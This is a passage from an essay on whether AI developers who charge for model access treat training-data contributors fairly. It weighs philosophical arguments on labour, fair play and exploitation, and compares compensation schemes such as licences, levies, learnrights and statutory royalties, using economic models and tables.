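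Commissioning new material is less practical for news, because a developer would have to send reporters to courts and council meetings, which amounts to running a newspaper. Commissioning replacements for most of the open web would also be far too expensive.

Leading AI developers have another advantage in programming. They can see the questions people ask their chatbots, so they know which answers to commission, and some users let them train on the conversations. Universities and small AI developers don't have this data. When a programmer solves a problem in a private chat instead of on Stack Overflow, the answer isn't available to them or to the next programmer with the same problem.

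## Whether charging for access without paying contributors is a fair exchange

What contributors have lost to AI doesn't settle whether developers have treated them unfairly. A baker who loses customers to a better bakery across the street is poorer, but the new bakery hasn't wronged him. Someone can also be wronged without losing anything, as when a neighbour takes their car overnight without asking and returns it by breakfast with a full tank.

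### Consent, payment and the division of gains

Critics complain that developers use data without asking or paying for it, and that they keep too much of the money from their models. A British House of Lords committee made all three complaints when it called it unfair for technology firms to use rights holders' data commercially "without permission or compensation" and to gain "vast financial rewards" (quoted in Pasquale and Sun, *Consent and Compensation*, 2024).

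Complaints about consent and payment need different answers. Suppose a developer trains on a novel without asking and then sends the novelist $5,000. If she would have refused at any price, the money doesn't resolve her complaint. If she had instead signed a licence for $2,500, she could complain only that the sum is too small compared with what the model earns. Pasquale and Sun therefore propose one remedy for owners who object to the use of their work and another for those who would accept money.

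Critics have drawn similar distinctions since the first popular image models. In *Can There be Art Without an Artist?*, Ghosh and Fossas (2022) distinguish between using artists' pictures without permission and shifting profits from artists to model owners. *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024) reports that some critics say unpaid training exploits authors, while others call it theft. Payment could end the exploitation, but it would answer the charge of theft only if the work's owner was willing to sell.

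Consent is also hard to establish. *A Shift In Artistic Practices through Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls for artists' explicit consent and cites as an example Stability AI's offer to exclude the work of artists who asked. Only artists who hear about such an opt-out can use it. The philosopher A. John Simmons argues in *The Principle of Fair Play* (1979) that people who merely go along with an arrangement haven't consented to it unless they were responding to a clear choice. By that standard, someone who clicked "accept" on a forum's terms ten years ago didn't consent to AI training.

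### The argument for a fair share

The case against the practice can take the form of a short argument:

1. A model depends on contributors' work.
2. The developer charges for access to the model.
3. Whoever profits from other people's work owes them a fair share.
4. Contributors have received no such share.
5. So charging for access without paying contributors is unfair.

A tiny contribution isn't in itself a reason to pay a novelist nothing, though a developer can object that the model would be almost identical without the novel. That objection does limit who can claim that the developer needed their work, because the claim is true of a million writers together but of almost none of them individually.

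Customers pay for more than chip time, though a developer might argue that they aren't paying for anyone's writing. An untrained model of the same size would use just as much chip time per token, but no lawyer would pay 19 cents for its random output. Developers' losses are also a weak reason not to pay contributors, because a company that runs at a loss still owes its suppliers, as OpenAI owes Microsoft for computing. But the losses do affect what contributors can ask for. OpenAI has no profit to share, so contributors who want money now have to ask for a fee or a share of revenue.

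Some contributors have been paid through licences or the Anthropic settlement. Jia and colleagues find that news licences are often lump sums, with no disclosed terms that raise the payment when the developer retrains its model or earns more from it. A flat fee can still be fair, just as a farmer who sells wheat at a good price has no further claim on the bread. But most contributors have received neither a flat fee nor a share of the earnings, unless free use of a chatbot counts as payment.

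The principle that whoever profits from others' work owes them a share is much too broad. A café beside a theatre profits from the actors' work, and a tutor can charge for explaining what she learned from a living author's textbook, but neither owes a share. Critics need a narrower principle that covers AI developers but not the café or the tutor, and they can look for one in ideas about labour, fair play, exploitation or reciprocity.

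### What labour entitles people to

John Locke, in his *Second Treatise* (1689), tries to explain how anyone can own part of a world that God gave to everybody in common. He argues that people own their labour, so someone who mixes his labour with an unowned thing comes to own it. A man who gathers acorns in a wood owns them as soon as he picks them up, at least where there is "enough, and as good left in common for others".

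The novelist started with a language and a stock of plots that belong to nobody, and added three years of labour. Locke tells latecomers not to meddle with "what was already improved by another's Labour", because they would be seeking the benefit of someone else's work. Training a model on her book looks like this kind of meddling.

Locke gives developers limited support. He says that nobody could feel injured by a man who takes a long drink from a river, since a whole river remains, and a developer's copy of a novel likewise leaves every word in place. But Locke is talking about water and land that nobody has worked on, and he doesn't extend the permission to a neighbour's crops.

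By Locke's argument that people own what their labour makes from common resources, a novelist has a claim to her own sentences but not to grammar, facts or familiar plots. A model mostly learns patterns that her book shares with thousands of others, and only sometimes memorises her wording. Locke's argument therefore gives her a good claim against a model that can reproduce her chapters, and a much weaker one against a model that has become slightly better at dialogue.

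Locke also argued that the acorn gatherer would have starved if he had needed permission from all mankind. That argument is weaker for a developer who would have to find a billion web writers, because many web pages already have owners and the acorns had none. The difficulty of asking contributors is a better reason to find a way to pay them cheaply than to pay them nothing.

His remarks on English common land fit the open web better. Villagers hold such land in common by law, and nobody may fence off part of it without the others' consent, because what remains would be worse for them than the whole. *A Shift In Artistic Practices* compares scraping to a "digital enclosure of the cultural commons". A crawler leaves the pages in place, so copying alone fences nothing off. The comparison becomes more accurate if websites respond to crawlers with paywalls or people stop answering questions in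 public, because readers then have less than before.

The developer's engineers have laboured too, and Locke credits labour with at least nine-tenths of the value of what people get from the earth. He argues that a man who farms ten acres, and gets from them what a hundred wild acres would have produced, has in effect given ninety acres to mankind. Nature, in his account, supplies little more than "almost worthless Materials". A developer can't describe training data that way, because the data is itself the product of labour.

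Locke counts the people who trained the oxen and dug the iron for the plough among those whose labour went into a loaf of bread. But he doesn't say that the iron miner may claim part of every loaf, and he treats turf that a servant cuts as the master's property. His theory helps show how many people's work is in a product, but it offers little guidance on how to divide the proceeds among them.

The same difficulty arises in deciding who should own what a model writes. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) asks whether the relevant labour is the user's, the engineers' or that of the creators whose works were in the training data. It argues that giving a user the whole output would be out of proportion to the little labour the user put in. The same objection applies to a developer that claims the entire value of its model for its engineers' work, and to a novelist who claims more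 than a tiny share. American law doesn't resolve the difficulty, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that effort alone doesn't earn copyright.

### Fair play and the public address system

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who restrict their freedom for a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. John Rawls set out the conditions in 1964, in a passage that Simmons quotes. The scheme must be just, benefit everyone in it, and need nearly everyone's cooperation. Cooperating must involve some sacrifice, and it must be possible to enjoy the benefits without contributing. Rawls held that a person who has accepted the benefits under these conditions has a duty to do his part.

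A repair forum nearly meets these conditions. Its members give up their evenings to answer strangers and get help with their own boilers in return. The forum works even though most visitors never post, so it doesn't need nearly everyone's cooperation, but Simmons considers that condition unnecessary. He imagines neighbours who agree not to water their lawns in the evening, to keep up the water pressure. A neighbour who waters his lawn anyway takes advantage of the others, even if half of them could have done so without lowering the pressure.

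The novelist is not part of such a scheme, because she writes alone and sells to anyone who will buy. Her claim is therefore weaker than the forum writer's on grounds of fair play, though it is stronger under copyright law.

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, rejects the whole principle. He imagines a neighbourhood in which some residents find a public address system and post a list assigning each adult one day a year to play records and tell stories over it. One man has occasionally opened his window and enjoyed the music. After 138 days his turn comes. Nozick thinks the man has no duty to take it, since he might have preferred to have neither the music nor the work. He adds that someone may not throw books into people's houses and then demand payment for them.

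If developers were in the position of Nozick's man at the window, people who posted their work unasked would have little claim to payment. Simmons replies to Nozick that accepting a benefit is different from merely receiving one. In his version of the neighbourhood, the residents vote to dig a well. Jones refuses to take part, but when the water proves good he goes to the well every night and takes some home. Simmons thinks Jones owes his share, even though he never consented, because he went out of his way to get the water.

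Developers are much more like Jones. They send crawlers from page to page and buy printed books to scan. They could also leave a forum alone without an inconvenience like keeping their windows shut all year. Simmons calls Jones a free rider even though Jones knows that nobody will miss the water he takes, so a developer would not be excused because copying leaves a forum intact.

The comparison is imperfect because Jones's neighbours expected everyone who used the well to help pay for it, while most forums let people read without contributing. If a reader's fair share is zero, a developer that only reads has done its part. This defence fails where the forum's owner has told crawlers to keep out, because the offer of free reading no longer includes them. It is more persuasive where people published their work for any use.

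Doing one's part also doesn't have to mean paying each writer. Simmons thinks a fair share should be proportional to the benefit, so a company that builds a product on the forum would owe more than a man with one leaking tap. Pasquale and Sun point out that search engines have historically sent readers to the sites they copied, while AI systems tend to replace the originals and leave out citations. A developer could do its part by sending readers to the forum, paying for its servers or giving its members something useful in return.

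### Exploitation and the fair price

*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) calls training on copyrighted work under cover of fair use a kind of exploitation, because models learn to mimic creators' style and voice, which threatens their livelihood. Whether that is accurate depends on how exploitation is defined. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2005), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer defines it as taking unfair advantage of someone. The victim need not end up worse off. If a shop raises the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $30 when a blizzard hits, a customer may gain from buying one and still have grounds to say the shop exploited her.

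Wertheimer also describes cases in which the other person makes no decision. Someone might sell photographs of a woman without her knowledge, or follow another car's taillights through dense fog. The philosopher Joel Feinberg called the second case harmless parasitism because the driver in front loses nothing.

A developer that trains on the forum writer's answers takes nothing away from him, like the driver who follows another car's taillights, but it makes money from something of his without his knowledge, like the seller of photographs. Pasquale and Sun describe AI as parasitic on its training data and warn that a parasite can overwhelm its host. Unlike the car in front, which loses nothing by being followed, a forum may lose its visitors to a chatbot that learned from it.

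Wertheimer shows why comparing each side's gains is an unreliable way to judge whether an exchange is fair. A surgeon who overcharges for a life-saving operation gains far less from it than the patient does, yet the patient is the one with a complaint. That a developer earns billions and a forum writer earns nothing therefore doesn't settle whether their exchange is unfair. The side that can more easily do without a deal often has more power, and a developer can do without any single book.

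Wertheimer considers another test promising, though not free of problems. It compares what each side received with what it would have received in a competitive market where everyone was well informed. Most contributors would be owed little under this test. Hundreds of people offer similar advice on radiators, so competition would push the price of the forum writer's answers close to zero, and paying him nothing would be nearly fair. The novelist might be owed more. Meta's staff discussed a budget that works out at $200 a book, and if that was the competitive price, a developer that paid her nothing took unfair advantage of her by $200.

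A contributor could reply that Wertheimer's test assumes what it should prove, because it treats writers as separate sellers whom a developer can play off against each other. Writers who bargained together would get more. But a competitive market also needs several buyers, and a lone developer can hold the price down. Under the test, then, a low price is unfair if it results from having few developers but acceptable if it results from having plenty of text. The abundance of text is probably the more important cause for most of the open web.

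### A debt to the shared stock of knowledge

Developers draw on a stock of knowledge that many generations built, so perhaps they should give something back. This argument doesn't depend on identifying anyone's contribution, so it would cover a Victorian engineer's manual as well as last year's forum posts.

Nozick denies that benefiting from language, institutions and customs that long-forgotten people created leaves us with a "general floating debt" that society can collect and use as it likes. He adds that people certainly needn't repay benefits that cost nothing to provide, least of all to people who didn't provide them.

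If AI developers owe a debt to the people whose work trained their models, those contributors owe a similar debt to the people they learned from. A novelist learns from other novels, and someone who writes repair advice on a forum learns from other people's repairs. People usually repay this debt by adding to what others can use. The novel will be free for everyone once its copyright expires, and the forum answers are free already. A developer might claim that its model adds far more, much as Locke argued that a farmer adds to the common stock by cultivating ten acres.

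The claim that this exchange is fair holds up better for some developers than for others. The universities behind Apertus released its parameters, so anyone can build on the model. A company that keeps its parameters secret may never have to publish them, and it can withdraw the model at any time. It still gives something back through free plans and published research, but on terms it sets.

Nozick's objection is hard to answer if reciprocity is meant as an enforceable debt. It has less force if reciprocity is an ordinary standard of decency, such as the expectation that a person who has learned a trade will help the next apprentice. Either way, the argument from reciprocity supports giving something back to the public rather than paying the forum writer, who has no better claim under it than a neighbour who never posted.

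### Learning, copying and the developer's costs

Defenders of the practice point out that anyone may learn from published work. A student can read a library's books on bridges, become an engineer and charge clients without owing the writers anything. The law professors Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey defend machine learning along these lines in *Fair Learning* (2021), arguing that training is often transformative because it "changes the purpose for which the work is used" (quoted in Pasquale and Sun).

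The two San Francisco judges disagreed about comparing AI training to human learning. Alsup likened the authors' complaint against Anthropic to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce competing books. Chhabria answered that a model, unlike a pupil, can help one person produce countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* (Pasquale, Malone and Ting, 2025) uses the same difference to argue that authors need a new right over AI training, because machines process text much faster and more cheaply than people.

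GPT-6 Astra's training text is as long as at least 83 million novels, which would take someone reading one a day about 228,000 years to finish. But scale alone doesn't make a harmless act wrong, just as a million people may learn from a book for free if one person may.

Scale matters because learning from a text can create competition for a limited number of readers and clients, even though the text itself never runs out. A student who learns from a bridge engineer's books becomes one more competitor who can take on only a few projects a year, whereas a model can compete for every suitable job at once. The custom of learning freely from others' work developed among people with limited capacity, many of whom went on to write books of their own. That is a good reason to ask whether the custom should extend to models, but it doesn't show that it shouldn't. The difference in scale also matters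 far more in illustration than in fields such as chemistry, where a textbook's author loses little when a model can explain a reaction.

Defenders add that copying leaves the original untouched. Nozick's remark about benefits that are no burden to provide supports them, since a crawler reading an old answer puts no burden on the forum writer. But copying a finished model also leaves the original untouched, and its developer would still object. The developer would reasonably say that somebody has to pay for the first copy, and the novelist can say the same about her three years of work.

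A developer can also defend its prices by pointing to the billions it spent before it knew whether anyone would pay. The model would not exist without that money, which is a good reason to let the developer charge, but not to leave data contributors unpaid. The developer's costs depend on whom it has to pay. If chips had been free, paying chip makers would also have seemed like an extra burden on the price. If the developer had to license its training data, it could say just as truthfully that its price repays its costs.

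A better argument is that investors lose everything if the model fails, while forum writers risk no money when a crawler visits. People who take a risk can fairly expect a larger reward, so the developer has grounds to offer contributors a fixed fee and keep the profits. This argument doesn't justify paying contributors nothing, and it gets weaker once customers have repaid the investment and a normal return on it.

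### Free use as payment in kind

Many contributors also use a chatbot for free, which could be an excellent bargain for the forum writer. The median American user values AI at about $132 a year. If a tenth of OpenAI's revenue were split equally among a billion web writers, he would get about $4. If he is a typical user, the free plan is worth more than 30 times that payment to him.

It is doubtful that the free plan compensates a contributor for anything, since he would keep it even if he deleted all his answers. He also gives something in return for it by viewing ads. Nozick's remark about books applies to developers too, because they can't hand out chatbots nobody asked for and then declare that this settles their old debts.

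Even if the free plan isn't a payment, a defender may only need to show that the forum writer is better off when developers use everybody's text without paying than he would be if they didn't, and so has little to complain about. That is quite likely true for him, but it would stop being true if the developer withdrew the free plan, which it has no obligation to keep.

The argument fails for someone who has lost her livelihood. Suppose a translator earned $40,000 a year until her clients switched to a chatbot, and she now earns $25,000 in a shop. To make up for the lost $15,000, the free plan would have to be worth $1,250 a month to her. In the March 2026 survey, only 12% of users turned down $500 to go a month without AI. Millions of other users do gain, but she doesn't share in their gains unless somebody transfers part of them to her.

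Her loss alone doesn't prove that the developer wronged her, any more than the baker's lost customers prove that the new bakery wronged him. As a contributor, she can complain that the developer used her translations without asking. As a displaced worker, she can complain that society has left her to bear the loss from a change that benefits others. The free plan resolves neither complaint. The second is mainly a matter for governments, which can help displaced workers whether or not their work was in the training data.

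### The same model at three prices

Comparing cases that differ only in the price of access shows the effect of charging. The invented model from earlier costs 100 to train and 1 per unit to serve. In each case, a developer trains it on the same unpaid work, and people use 200 units, each worth 10 to them. In the first case, a donor covers the whole cost of 300.

| | Given away | Sold at cost | Sold at a profit |
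|---|---|---|---|
| Price per unit | 0 | 1.50 | 3 |
| Who covers the cost of 300 | A donor | Users | Users |
| Users' gain | 2,000 | 1,700 | 1,400 |
| Developer's profit | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Contributors' income from the model | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The complaint about consent is equally strong in all three cases, since a novelist who didn't want her book in the model has the same objection when the model is free. Free models could displace the most illustrators and translators because they attract the most clients. People who object mainly to lost work therefore have more reason to worry about cheap models than about profitable ones.

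Selling access at cost gives contributors a stronger complaint about unequal treatment. Customers' payments go to the engineers, the electricity company and the chip maker, but not to the people who wrote the text. The donor in the first case also pays those suppliers, but sales provide a regular income from which the developer could pay contributors too.

The developer can claim some of the profit of 300 as a reward for risk. If 300 is more than a normal return, the developer needs another reason to keep the excess, and contributors can point out that their work helped to create it. But users gain almost five times as much as the developer, so if the whole benefit were divided by contribution, users would owe something too.

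Charging can also conflict with a contributor's reason for giving work away. The forum writer wrote for free to help strangers, and a free model continues to serve that purpose. Wertheimer says it would be odd to claim that a hospital exploits its volunteers merely because it doesn't pay them. The claim would be less odd if the volunteers had served patients free soup and then found the hospital selling it. The forum writer could reasonably object to a subscription while welcoming a free service. The novelist sells her work, so she has less reason to object when others sell theirs, as long as she gets paid.

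A company may give a model away to sell advertising or to weaken a competitor. The contributors' complaint about how the gains are divided then applies to whatever the company earns by doing so.

If the developer could instead train an equally good model entirely on books whose copyright had expired, and still sold it at 3, hardly anyone would object to the price. Charging for a model is therefore not unfair in itself. Any unfairness comes from charging for a model built on the unpaid work of people who have a claim to payment, and the strength of that claim differs a good deal between the novelist and the forum writer.

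### When rivals train on a developer's answers

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to develop competing models. A rival that did so could argue, as developers do against contributors, that it learned from text it could lawfully read, left the original model intact, and spent its own money on training. It would also have paid for that text. In the earlier example, 10 billion tokens cost the rival $400,000, far more than most contributors have ever received.

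Developers can point out that customers who open an account agree not to train a rival model on the answers, while readers of an open web page usually sign nothing. This is a real difference, but to be consistent, a developer that relies on it has to respect other people's conditions too, including a forum's terms that forbid scraping or a robots.txt file that blocks crawlers.

A developer might say that a rival's model competes directly with its own, whereas a chatbot trained on a novel does many things besides writing fiction. That argument works against someone who wrote a chemistry textbook, but poorly against an illustrator whose clients now use an image model. Direct competition also counted against Ross Intelligence in court.

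The best reason to treat the two cases differently is that a rival imitating GPT-6.2 Astra takes most of what it wants from a single company, which may lose billions in sales, while a developer takes a tiny amount from each of millions of people. A developer could therefore reasonably demand a large payment from a rival while offering the forum writer a few dollars, or perhaps nothing if paying him would cost more than he was owed. But this doesn't justify refusing to pay contributors as a group, since together they supplied at least as much to the developer as the developer supplied to its rival.

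Developers can therefore consistently hold that anyone may learn from any text they can lawfully read, but then rivals may learn from their models' answers. At the other extreme, they can hold that whoever pays to produce something valuable may set terms for its use in training, as long as they accept that authors may do so too. A developer can also defend a rule in between, such as that nobody may train a direct substitute without permission, but it would have to let illustrators and translators invoke the same rule.

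Contributors also have to be consistent. A novelist who says that all learning from her books requires payment has to explain why she paid the novelists she learned from nothing beyond the price of their books. If she answers that a person is different from a machine that can serve every reader at once, she is relying on scale and competition, the same grounds on which a developer objects to its rival.

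## Ways of paying contributors and who would bear the cost

People who agree that developers should pay contributors still disagree about how. The main schemes differ in who pays, who receives the money, how they set the amount and how much it costs to run them:

| Scheme | Who pays | Who receives | How the sum is set | Cost of running it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual licence | The developer | The owner who signs | Bargaining | High for each contract |
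| Collective licence | Developers | Members of a collecting society | Bargaining by the society | About a tenth of the money |
| Levy or statutory licence | All developers above some size | Owners of the works used | A law or public authority | Similar, plus finding the owners |
| Revenue sharing | A platform or developer | Its own contributors | A percentage in a contract | Low by volume, very high by influence |
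| Charge per crawl | The crawler's operator | The website's owner | A price per page | Low |
| Tax or public shareholding | Developers or their shareholders | Everyone | A legislature | Low |

Individual licences are already in use. They pay the novelist $2,500 on HarperCollins's terms and the forum writer nothing.

Under a charge per crawl, a website blocks an AI crawler unless the crawler's operator pays, say, a tenth of a cent per page. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, began testing such a system in July 2025. At that price a developer would pay $1 million for a billion pages, and the forum writer's fifty answers would earn the forum's owner 5 cents. The developer can train on its copy again without paying, so the charge probably raises more from chatbots that look up pages while answering. It also fails against crawlers disguised as ordinary readers.

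The picture library Shutterstock licenses its collection to AI developers and shares part of the revenue with contributors according to how many pictures each supplied (Chaimanowong, 2026, *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*). Counting pictures takes little computation, but it gives people a reason to upload thousands of AI-generated ones. Paying by each picture's influence on the output would weaken that incentive, but it would require calculating Shapley values, which takes much more computation.

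Taxes and public shareholdings avoid the question of who contributed what. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from invested oil money since 1982, and a government could do the same with shares in AI companies. A 5% stake in Anthropic would be worth $75 billion at its offer price, or about $220 for each American. Existing shareholders would bear the cost if the government took the shares for nothing, and taxpayers would if it bought them. Nobody would receive cash until the company paid dividends or the government sold its shares. Everyone would get the same amount, whether or not they had written anything used in training, which fits the argument that developers owe the public as a whole rather than particular people.

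### A right to license learning

Thomas Malone, a management professor at MIT, proposed in 2023 giving copyright owners an exclusive right to license their work for AI training, according to MIT Sloan. Pasquale and colleagues developed this "learnright" into a full proposal. Under Judge Alsup's ruling, a developer can train on the novelist's book after buying one copy. If she held a learnright, the developer would need her permission, and courts would no longer have to decide whether training is fair use.

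*Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era. We Need 'Learnright.'* (Malone and Pasquale, 2026) describes a market in which owners who want protection would register, then choose a broker to negotiate for them. Alternatively, a single clearinghouse could sell licences for everyone, much as the American society ASCAP collects royalties from radio stations for songwriters. Supply and demand would set the prices, and large companies would pay more than small ones. Auditors would check the training data, employees could earn rewards for reporting unlicensed use, and violators would owe penalties on top of the licence fees. Checking training data is much easier than tracing a model's answers back to their sources, which researchers can't yet do reliably.

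A right to refuse doesn't guarantee a good price, because a developer that can do without any one novel can still make novelists compete on price, like the two owners of identical repair guides. Novelists can do better by licensing as a group. Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, propose that an AI output should count as infringing only if the model couldn't have generated it without the work in question. Under that test, an output may depend on a group of novels without depending on any one of them, so a licence for the group can be worth more than the members' separate licences combined.

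RightsTech's *Could a 'Learnright' Be the Solution to the AI vs. Copyright Question?* identifies antitrust law as the harder obstacle, because the bargaining power of a single seller of licences for all the major news outlets could make it look like a cartel. The learnright proposal also has no statutory text, so it is unclear how a law would define "learning" without covering activities that are legal today.

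### Whether collective licences can work

Negotiating separately with every owner is impractical, so much of the debate concerns collecting societies. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025) found that 19 European societies spent an average of 10.1% of their income on administration, which is cheap compared with a $500 negotiation over a $200 book. But these societies mostly handle music and print, and they know who their members are, whereas about 13% of in-copyright books in the EU have owners nobody can find. Clearing rights can cost 20 to 50 times as much as scanning the works.

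ASCAP also has an easier job than a society for training data would. A radio station can list the songs it played, but a chatbot's answer comes with no list of the works that influenced it. Matthew Sag, a copyright law professor, recommends on his website an essay about the technical and economic reasons why ASCAP's model doesn't transfer to language models. A society could still divide the money by a simple rule, such as an equal sum for each book.

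Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, assessed the feasibility of collective licences for training data in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. In an earlier article she predicted that payments to individual owners "would likely be very modest". Pasquale and Sun quote this prediction and reply that a single payment of $50 million from Microsoft would provide $250 for each of 200,000 books. That payment would have been less than a thousandth of Microsoft's 2023 profit. Samuelson's prediction still holds for forum writers, because the same $50 million split among a billion web writers would give each of them 5 cents.

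### A levy on revenue

Under Pasquale and Sun's proposal, owners could object to the use of their work, and those who didn't would be paid automatically. An owner who documents that a model's output infringes her copyright could demand that the developer remove her work, and a developer that didn't handle the request in good faith would face a fine. Making this demand would cost her far less than a lawsuit, which averages $278,000 from pretrial to appeal. She would have less control than under a learnright, because a novelist who simply dislikes AI couldn't demand removal until she found infringing output. Developers would pay a levy for the remaining works they haven't licensed.

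*A literature review of "lawful" text and data mining* describes a proposal to adapt Europe's levy on private copying to AI. The United States has a similar levy. Since 1992, manufacturers of digital audio recorders have owed 2% of each machine's wholesale price, with a minimum of $1 and a maximum of $8, because buyers might use the machines to copy music.

Pasquale and Sun illustrate their levy with a rate of 5% of revenue. Applied to the two largest independent developers, it gives:

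| | Anthropic, April to June 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Levy at 5% | $580 million | $654 million |
| Operating result without the levy | $974 million profit | $20.92 billion loss |
| Operating result with the levy | $394 million profit | $21.57 billion loss |

The levy would take 60% of Anthropic's profit but add only 3% to OpenAI's loss. A 5% tax on operating profit would raise $49 million from Anthropic and nothing from OpenAI. If a tenth of Anthropic's levy went to administration, $522 million would remain for the quarter. That would be $1,044 for each of 500,000 books, or 52 cents for each of a billion web writers.

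Pasquale and Sun also suggest that data might be worth as much as either of a developer's other main inputs, skilled staff and computing. Paying contributors as much as it spent on computing that quarter would have cost Anthropic $5.6 billion and turned its profit into a loss of $4.6 billion. The three inputs may all be essential without being equally valuable, just as bread needs both flour and salt but a baker spends far more on flour.

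A levy on revenue also needs a common definition of revenue. Anthropic counts the share of a sale that a marketplace keeps, and OpenAI doesn't. If a marketplace kept $20 of a $100 sale, Anthropic would owe $5 under a 5% levy and OpenAI would owe $4. A company that includes AI in a search engine or an office program could argue that very little of its income comes from AI.

### Who would end up poorer

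Developers would pay the levy, but how much of the cost they bear depends on how far they can raise prices or pay suppliers less. Competition makes it easier to pass the levy on to users. Suppose several developers charge 1.50, which just covers their costs. With a 5% levy on revenue, they would have to charge 1.50 / 0.95 = 1.58 to avoid losing money, so users would bear the whole levy.

A developer without competitors is already charging as much as it profitably can. Suppose its marginal cost is c, the levy rate is r, and demand falls in a straight line until nobody buys at a price of 5. Its most profitable price is:

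p = [5 + c / (1 − r)] / 2

When c is 1, a 5% levy raises the price from 3 to 3.03. The levy is about 0.15 per unit, so users pay around a sixth of it through higher prices and the developer pays the rest.

Suppliers could also bear part of the cost. When data centres are scarce, their owners charge whatever developers can afford. If the levy reduces what developers can afford from 10 to 9.50, and the building has no other use, the owner loses 0.50 in rent. Nvidia could also cut its prices, since its gross margin is about 75%. Over time, though, lower rents would discourage construction, and the resulting shortage could shift some of the cost back to users.

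A flat licence fee doesn't rise with sales, so a developer has no reason to change the price it charges after paying one. Its investors therefore bear the cost at first. If the fee keeps new developers out of the market, weaker competition may later raise prices for users.

Contributors are also users, so a levy could cost them more in higher prices than it pays them. A 5% levy on OpenAI's revenue, at its third-quarter rate, would give the forum writer about $2 a year if it were shared equally among a billion web writers. If he had a $20 monthly subscription and its price rose by 5%, he would pay $12 more a year. He gains only because he uses the free plan, and he might still see more advertisements there.

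### A licence that owners can't refuse

In a study for the European Parliament, Peukert, an economist at the University of Lausanne, recommends a statutory licence that would let developers train on every work and require them to pay a royalty set by a public authority. The aim is to encourage new works, since paying for existing ones does not increase supply.

In his model, the value of AI to users depends on the stock of existing works D, the share of it that developers may use σ, and the flow of new works μ:

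value = D × σ^γ × μ^m

μ is 1 when creators produce enough to keep the stock up to date, and lower when they produce less. Peukert estimates it from the photography site Unsplash, where uploads fell by 21.4% after the site released pictures for commercial AI research. Without payment μ is therefore 0.786. He sets m at 0.5, so the value of AI falls by 11%. With γ at 2.88, losing part of the stock hurts more than proportionally. In one large image collection about 2% of owners opted out, which would reduce the value by another 6%.

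With κ for the strength of competition, between 0 and 1, and r for the royalty as a share of revenue, the price users pay is:

price = value × (1 − κ) / (1 − κ × r)

Peukert adds up the gains of users, AI companies and creators and subtracts the cost of administration and of producing the additional works:

| Policy | Total gain per year | Creators' gain after the cost of additional works |
|---|---|---|
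| Statutory licence at the best royalty | $98.8 billion | $3 million |
| Licensing market with equal bargaining power | $84.6 billion | $32.2 billion |
| Free use | $79.8 billion | None |
| Free use unless the owner opts out | $73.9 billion | None |
| Licensing on the terms best for creators | $63.6 billion | $43.0 billion |

The statutory licence comes out best because it keeps all the data available and pays creators just enough to produce the missing works. Creators receive about $2.2 billion but spend nearly all of it producing those works, so they end up with little share in the profits of AI.

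Peukert's figures imply that the best royalty is around half of AI companies' revenue, though he describes it as modest. Administration costs $243 million, a tenth of the royalties, so the royalties come to $2.43 billion, while the companies keep $2.3 billion. In the licensing market, the same calculation gives a royalty of about 97%. The $14 billion advantage of a statutory licence therefore comes from comparing it with a market in which creators take almost all the revenue. Actual licences pay a far smaller share. News Corp receives about $50 million a year from OpenAI, well under 1% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

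The industry is also much larger now than in the calibration. Royalties of $2.43 billion would be just over 2% of what OpenAI and Anthropic now earn in a year. If the amount needed to sustain new work hasn't grown with their revenue, a rate much lower than half would be enough.

Peukert's conclusion that users would bear most of the cost depends on competition being nearly perfect, which means a κ close to 1 in his model. The ratio of users' gains to companies' profits equals κ / [2 × (1 − κ)]. His results give a ratio of 42, so κ is about 0.99, and a 5% royalty would raise prices by 5.2%. If κ were 0.5, the same royalty would raise prices by 2.6%. The present market, with a few large sellers, may well fall between these two cases.

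The cost of new works is even less certain. Peukert bases it on an estimate that a song cost $1.14 to produce in 2011, or $1.64 in 2025 dollars. At that price, $2.2 billion would pay for 1.3 billion works, but the same sum would pay for very few novels that each take three years to write. He stresses that his numbers illustrate the model and are not policy advice. He also finds that setting the royalty slightly too low does more harm than setting it slightly too high, a result that depends less on these numbers. A royalty that is too low leaves works unwritten, while one that is too high mostly moves money from users to creators.

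A statutory licence doesn't help a novelist who would refuse to license her work at any price. Peukert argues that an owner who withdraws her work ignores the loss to everyone who uses AI. That is a reason to override her objection if the only aim is to maximise the total gain, but it doesn't address her complaint about consent.

### When payment costs creators their customers

In Peukert's model, payment keeps creators working. In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) show that payment can also make creators lose their customers. They model a platform like Shutterstock that sells photographers' pictures alongside images from an AI model trained on those pictures.

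Two photographers, L and H, supply the platform, and H's pictures are better. Customers' tastes are spread evenly along a line, with L's style at one end and H's at the other. A customer who buys a photograph gains:

gain = quality − price − distance from the photographer's style

If the model has trained on both photographers' work, a customer can get an AI image that suits her taste exactly:

gain = AI quality − price of AI image

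The AI's quality is the average of the two photographers' quality, plus the quality the model had before it trained on their pictures. The platform sets one price for all photographs and another for AI images. Each photographer then decides whether to stay. Staying costs her something, but if she leaves, the platform can no longer train on her pictures. Finally, customers choose what to buy.

Photographers always receive a share of the revenue from their own sales. If the platform doesn't compensate them for AI training, it keeps all the revenue from AI images and requires them to let it train on their work. If it does compensate them, photographers may opt out, and the platform divides the same share of AI revenue equally among those who stay in.

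The table applies their formulas to the values in their illustrations, converted into dollars for 1,000 customers. Before accounting for any mismatch in taste, a picture is worth $40 from L, $70 from H and $55 from the AI. The photographers' share is 30%.

| | Before AI | AI without compensation | AI with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a photograph | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of an AI image | – | $55 | $55 |
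| Customers of L | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Customers of H | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| Customers of the AI | – | 602 | 925 |
| L's income after costs | $516 | $0 | $7,116 |
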